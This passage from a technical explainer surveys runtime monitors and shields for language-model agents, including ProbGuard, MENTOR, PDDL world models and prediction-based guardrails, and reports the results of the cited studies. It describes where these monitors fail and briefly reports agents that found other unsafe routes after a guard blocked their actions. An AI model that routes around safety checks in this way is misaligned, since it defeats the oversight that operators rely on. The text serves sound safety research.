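for valid transitions and zero for all others. The designer decides which transitions are valid. In a driving version of the system, for instance, a car that has crashed cannot go on to reach its destination. If the designer wrongly rules out a real transition, its probability is zero whatever the records contain.

Smoothing gives a cautious estimate of a transition's probability, but the true probability can be higher. Suppose a state has four valid successors, one of them unsafe, and none of the 20 recorded transitions from that state led to the unsafe one. The smoothing formula gives the unsafe transition a probability of 1/24, or 4.2%, while the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval extends to 17%.

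A small chain with invented numbers shows how the fourth step works. While the robot is cooking, it finishes safely next with a probability of 70% and leaves the kitchen with a probability of 30%. Once out, it returns in time with a probability of 80% and otherwise breaks the rule. If *x* is the probability of staying safe from the kitchen and *y* the probability from outside it, then

x = 0.7 + 0.3y and y = 0.8x,

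so *x* is about 92% and *y* about 74%. With a threshold of 90%, the monitor intervenes as soon as the robot leaves. With a threshold of 70%, it doesn't intervene until the rule has been broken. The calculation also depends on the safe ending. If the robot cooked forever, it would eventually break the rule, and both probabilities would be zero.

The robot's chance of staying safe should fall with every minute it is away, but the chain gives the same 74% after one minute and after nine, because no predicate distinguishes them. The abstraction has again lost the Markov property. Adding the predicate "away for more than five minutes" would let the monitor react to the delay, but it would also create more states and leave fewer records for each.

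### What the monitor achieved

ProbGuard can intervene by halting the agent or by adding a warning to its prompt. The warning contains the rule, the current abstract state and the risky transition with its probability. When ProbGuard only warns, it is not a shield in the strict sense, because the agent can ignore the warning.

Wang and colleagues tested both modes on simulated household tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old language model.

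| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Halting at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed only about a tenth of its tasks. These reductions did not come only from the agent doing less, because unsafe outcomes per completed task also fell, from 0.68 without a monitor to 0.29 with warnings and 0.25 with the strictest halting rule.

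These are experimental results without a formal guarantee. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 recorded runs, while the bound they cite would require between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household tasks. Even with enough runs, the bound would not cover a poor choice of predicates.

In the driving tests, which used conventional self-driving software instead of a language model, the threshold affected both how early the monitor warned and how often it raised false alarms. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no alarms on safe runs. Its average warning came more than six seconds before the violation in four of the seven scenarios, but less than a second before it in the other three. At 0.7, the longest average warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

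### When the agent changes

An MDP describes only the environment's responses, not the agent's choices. ProbGuard's chain merges the two, because the probability of moving from one abstract state to the next is

P(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over all actions *a*, π(a | s) is the probability that the recorded agent chooses *a*, and T is the environment's response. The 16.85% in the stove example partly reflects how often one particular agent turns on stoves.

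If the operator replaces the language model, rewrites its prompt or gives it different tasks, π changes and the chain may no longer be accurate. Suppose a new agent has only a 50% chance of returning to the kitchen in time. In the chain with invented numbers, the true probability of staying safe when the agent is outside the kitchen falls from 74% to 41%, but the monitor continues to use 74%. Wang and colleagues did not measure this effect in their experiments. The obvious precaution is to record new runs after every change to the agent.

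The chain also does not record which action caused a transition. It can therefore be used to identify a dangerous situation, but ranking the actions that might lead out of it requires a model that includes actions.

### Planning rules and programs written by language models

A designer can ask a language model to write a finite model from a description. A common format is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which specifies the preconditions and effects of each action. For example, "leave the kitchen" has the precondition that the agent is in the kitchen and the effect that it no longer is. These rules describe what an action does, not how often an agent takes it, so they stay valid when the agent changes.

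*PDDLCoder* (2026) describes an agent that writes and revises PDDL rules without human help. A conventional planning program can then find a sequence of actions that provably reaches the goal, if the rules match the real task. On a benchmark of 711 planning problems, earlier systems that wrote rules scored at most 45.3%, while language models that planned directly scored up to 74.5%. PDDLCoder outperformed both, so writing an explicit model does not necessarily reduce performance.

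However, rules that run can still be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL had the intended meaning. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with newer language models. Five language models wrote finite models of nine simple games, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly.

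Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because the comparison ignored differences in naming but counted differences in level of detail. Djaffal and colleagues also switched off the language models' reasoning mode, so the same models may do better with it on.

The main error was added structure, and its effect on a shield depends on what the language model adds. An extra outcome only makes the shield more conservative, but an extra action can make it unsound. If the model of the kitchen includes "switch off the stove remotely" and the real stove has no such function, leaving the kitchen appears safe when it isn't. Missing structure is also dangerous, and the language models reproduced only 31% to 56% of the reference structure on average, depending on the model.

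### Why passing the tests may not be enough

The usual check on a generated program is to compare its predictions with recorded transitions. The coding agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) does this after every change to its Python model. This check can only find errors that contradict past observations, so it misses mistakes about events that have never occurred.

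*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured the effect of omitting a special rule for deciding the winner from a program that models a board game. The rule settled 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. A program without the rule could predict every transition in a random sample correctly. A planner using such a program won 40.4% of games against an opponent with the correct rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the correct rules.

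If a rule comes into play in a fraction *r* of random games, the chance that *N* games all miss it is (1 − r)^N. For this rule, the chance is 60% with 20 games and 8% with 100. Aguilar Martín multiplies this chance by the harm that lacking the rule would cause to get the expected harm. For a shield, that harm could be an accident, and a capable agent may often encounter an event that is rare in random games.

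Showing the language models more transitions did not repair the programs. The models correctly encoded the rules in their instructions but did not infer the missing rule from examples. Changing the test was more effective. In a small game designed to expose the problem, 2,000 random games revealed no fault in a program that inferred the hidden state. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of them with a game played by a competent planner, the test found the fault.

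Language models can also repair faulty planning rules, though not reliably. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) gave models some example plans that should succeed and others that should fail. The best model scored 0.87 on a measure of repair quality, compared with 0.49 for a conventional algorithm. Even in the best setting, the repaired rules passed only 92% of the tests on average, but a program can reject the repairs that fail.

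### MENTOR: enforcing a written procedure

A designer can avoid modelling most of the environment if the rules concern only the agent's own tool calls. The traffic-light shield needed no model of the world for the same reason. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, apply this idea to company manuals. Their example is an agent that books business trips under three rules:

- Check the distance before making any booking.
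- Do not book a flight for a trip of less than 500 km.
- Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat.

A language model translates the manual into temporal logic. The first rule becomes

¬(book train ∨ book flight) W check distance,

where ∨ means "or" and W means "weak until". The agent may not book anything until it has checked the distance, and may never book if it never checks. MENTOR applies the rule to each route separately, so checking Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

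Temporal logic works with true-or-false statements and is poorly suited to arguments such as names, dates and prices. MENTOR therefore expresses the business-class rule as a condition on the arguments of the booking call. A solver checks the condition and, if the call violates it, looks for permitted values.

The program then turns the temporal rules into a finite game. The agent chooses a tool call and the environment determines the result, such as a distance above or below 500 km. Each state of the game records which requirements still apply. MENTOR blocks every call after which the agent could no longer comply with the manual, much as the most permissive strategy does. It also marks calls that make progress and prevents the agent from finishing while a duty, such as making the booking, is unfulfilled.

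When MENTOR blocks a call, it returns the rule and a suggested next step. This guidance matters because language-model agents often respond badly to a bare refusal. In one experiment that Dantas and colleagues review, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. If MENTOR can access the probabilities of the agent's next words, it can also prevent the agent from writing a forbidden tool's name.

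Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. The table shows results for one commercial model on the four parts of the MANTRA benchmark.

| Part of the benchmark | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gained between 3 and 14 percentage points. Each part has 43 to 57 tasks, with standard errors of about 5 to 8 points, so the smallest gains could be chance. On a separate set of banking tasks, the open-weight model Llama 3.1 rose from 0% to 76%. The overall improvement is convincing, but the success rates are still far below what a guarantee would require.

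The game is exact, so the main weaknesses lie in the two places where a language model connects it to the world. During construction, one language model translates the manual into rules and another writes test cases. The process repeats until the rules and tests agree or it reaches a limit. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not prove the rules correct. Both models read the same manual, so they could misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

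At run time, another language model converts the request and any free-text results into labels such as "500 km or more". A wrong label has the same effect as an error by TaxiNet, because the shield applies the rules for the wrong state. If the model labels a 300 km trip "500 km or more", MENTOR permits the flight.

### Asking a language model what will happen

The simplest alternative is to skip the finite model and ask a language model to predict the consequences of each proposed action. This needs no predicates and works in any environment that the language model can describe. But each prediction is new text. By contrast, a world model written as code can be inspected, replayed and verified independently, as the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out.

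*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions with four language models. The table compares agents that received no predictions with agents whose actions had to pass a prediction-based check. Scores for digital tasks run from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the share of household tasks completed with confirmed safety.

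| Model | Safety, digital tasks | Completion, digital tasks | Safe success, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The check improved safety on digital tasks for all four models, but on household tasks only Gemini clearly benefited. With the check, the models had to process 6.3 times as much text on digital tasks and 3.2 times as much on household tasks. When the agents could choose whether to consult the predictions, safety on digital tasks fell for two of the four models.

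Zhao and colleagues then corrupted the predictions to test whether their content mattered. Replacing the text with irrelevant material raised Qwen's safety score by a further 3.5 points, but task completion fell by 10.5 points. Inverting the predictions gave a safety score of 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7. Much of the benefit may therefore come from interrupting the agent or blocking its actions rather than from foresight.

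Accurate information did not solve the problem either. In another version, the check ran the proposed action in a copy of the environment and reported the result. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, because a correct report about one action does not prevent a violation several steps later. The ordinary predictions also tended to miss more of the risks that were further ahead.

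A finite model handles this part of the problem better because the calculation covers every sequence of steps in the model. But the experiment did not test a finite model, so it does not show that one would have made these agents safer. Running the same test with corrupted content would be useful for ProbGuard, because its warnings might also work partly by making the agent reconsider.

### Could the approach extend to open environments?

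Some researchers want verifiable models to cover much more than a kitchen or a booking procedure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents build such models as they go. When an agent enters unfamiliar surroundings, a language model describes them in a program, using a language such as PRISM. A verifier checks the program and returns any counterexamples, which the language model uses to revise it.

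Delgrange's example is a delivery robot in a warehouse. If a corridor is blocked, the language model rewrites the program and the robot plans another route. A rarely used shortcut is harder. The model may predict that it is safe only because the robot has never met a forklift there, so the verifier has to track where the model has enough data and mark the shortcut as uncertified. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda and warns that generated programs may be inconsistent, repeated verification may be slow and errors in the abstraction could grow.

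Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, give a reason to certify a model in parts. They prove that an agent of a broad class that is not optimal cannot stay within a fixed margin of the best possible performance on every goal, however complex. They therefore test single transitions. The agent chooses between goals that differ in how often an action must have a given result in *n* attempts, and the point at which it switches goals reveals the probability it implicitly assigns to that result. If the agent's success rate on these goals is within a fraction δ of the best possible, the error in this probability is at most

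1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ · p(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ),

where *p* is the true probability. For *n* = 50, δ = 0.01 and *p* = 0.5, the limit is about 1.3 percentage points.

That is precise for a test that only observes behaviour, but errors of this size at every step could add up to 100 percentage points within 80 steps. The theorem also assumes a finite environment that the agent fully observes. The certification procedure needs the true probability as an input, so it can show that an agent understands a known transition but can't supply a model of an unknown one.

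*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection. A shield needs a model of the environment and a specification that a program can check against it, but a language-model agent typically has neither. Its understanding of the environment is implicit in its parameters and context. Much of what users want from it, such as sound reasoning, is not a property of any state a designer could label.

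The objection applies fully to an agent that researches a company and writes a report on it. Predicates can record which files the agent opened and whether it sent the report outside the company, but not whether its conclusions are right. Lin and colleagues accept that shields suit dangers a designer can specify in advance, including irreversible tool calls and permission boundaries. For the remaining errors, they suggest estimating how reliable the agent is at each point, so that the agent can ask for clarification or hand the decision to a person. Such estimates carry no formal guarantee, and Lin and colleagues found little research that combines them with a shield.
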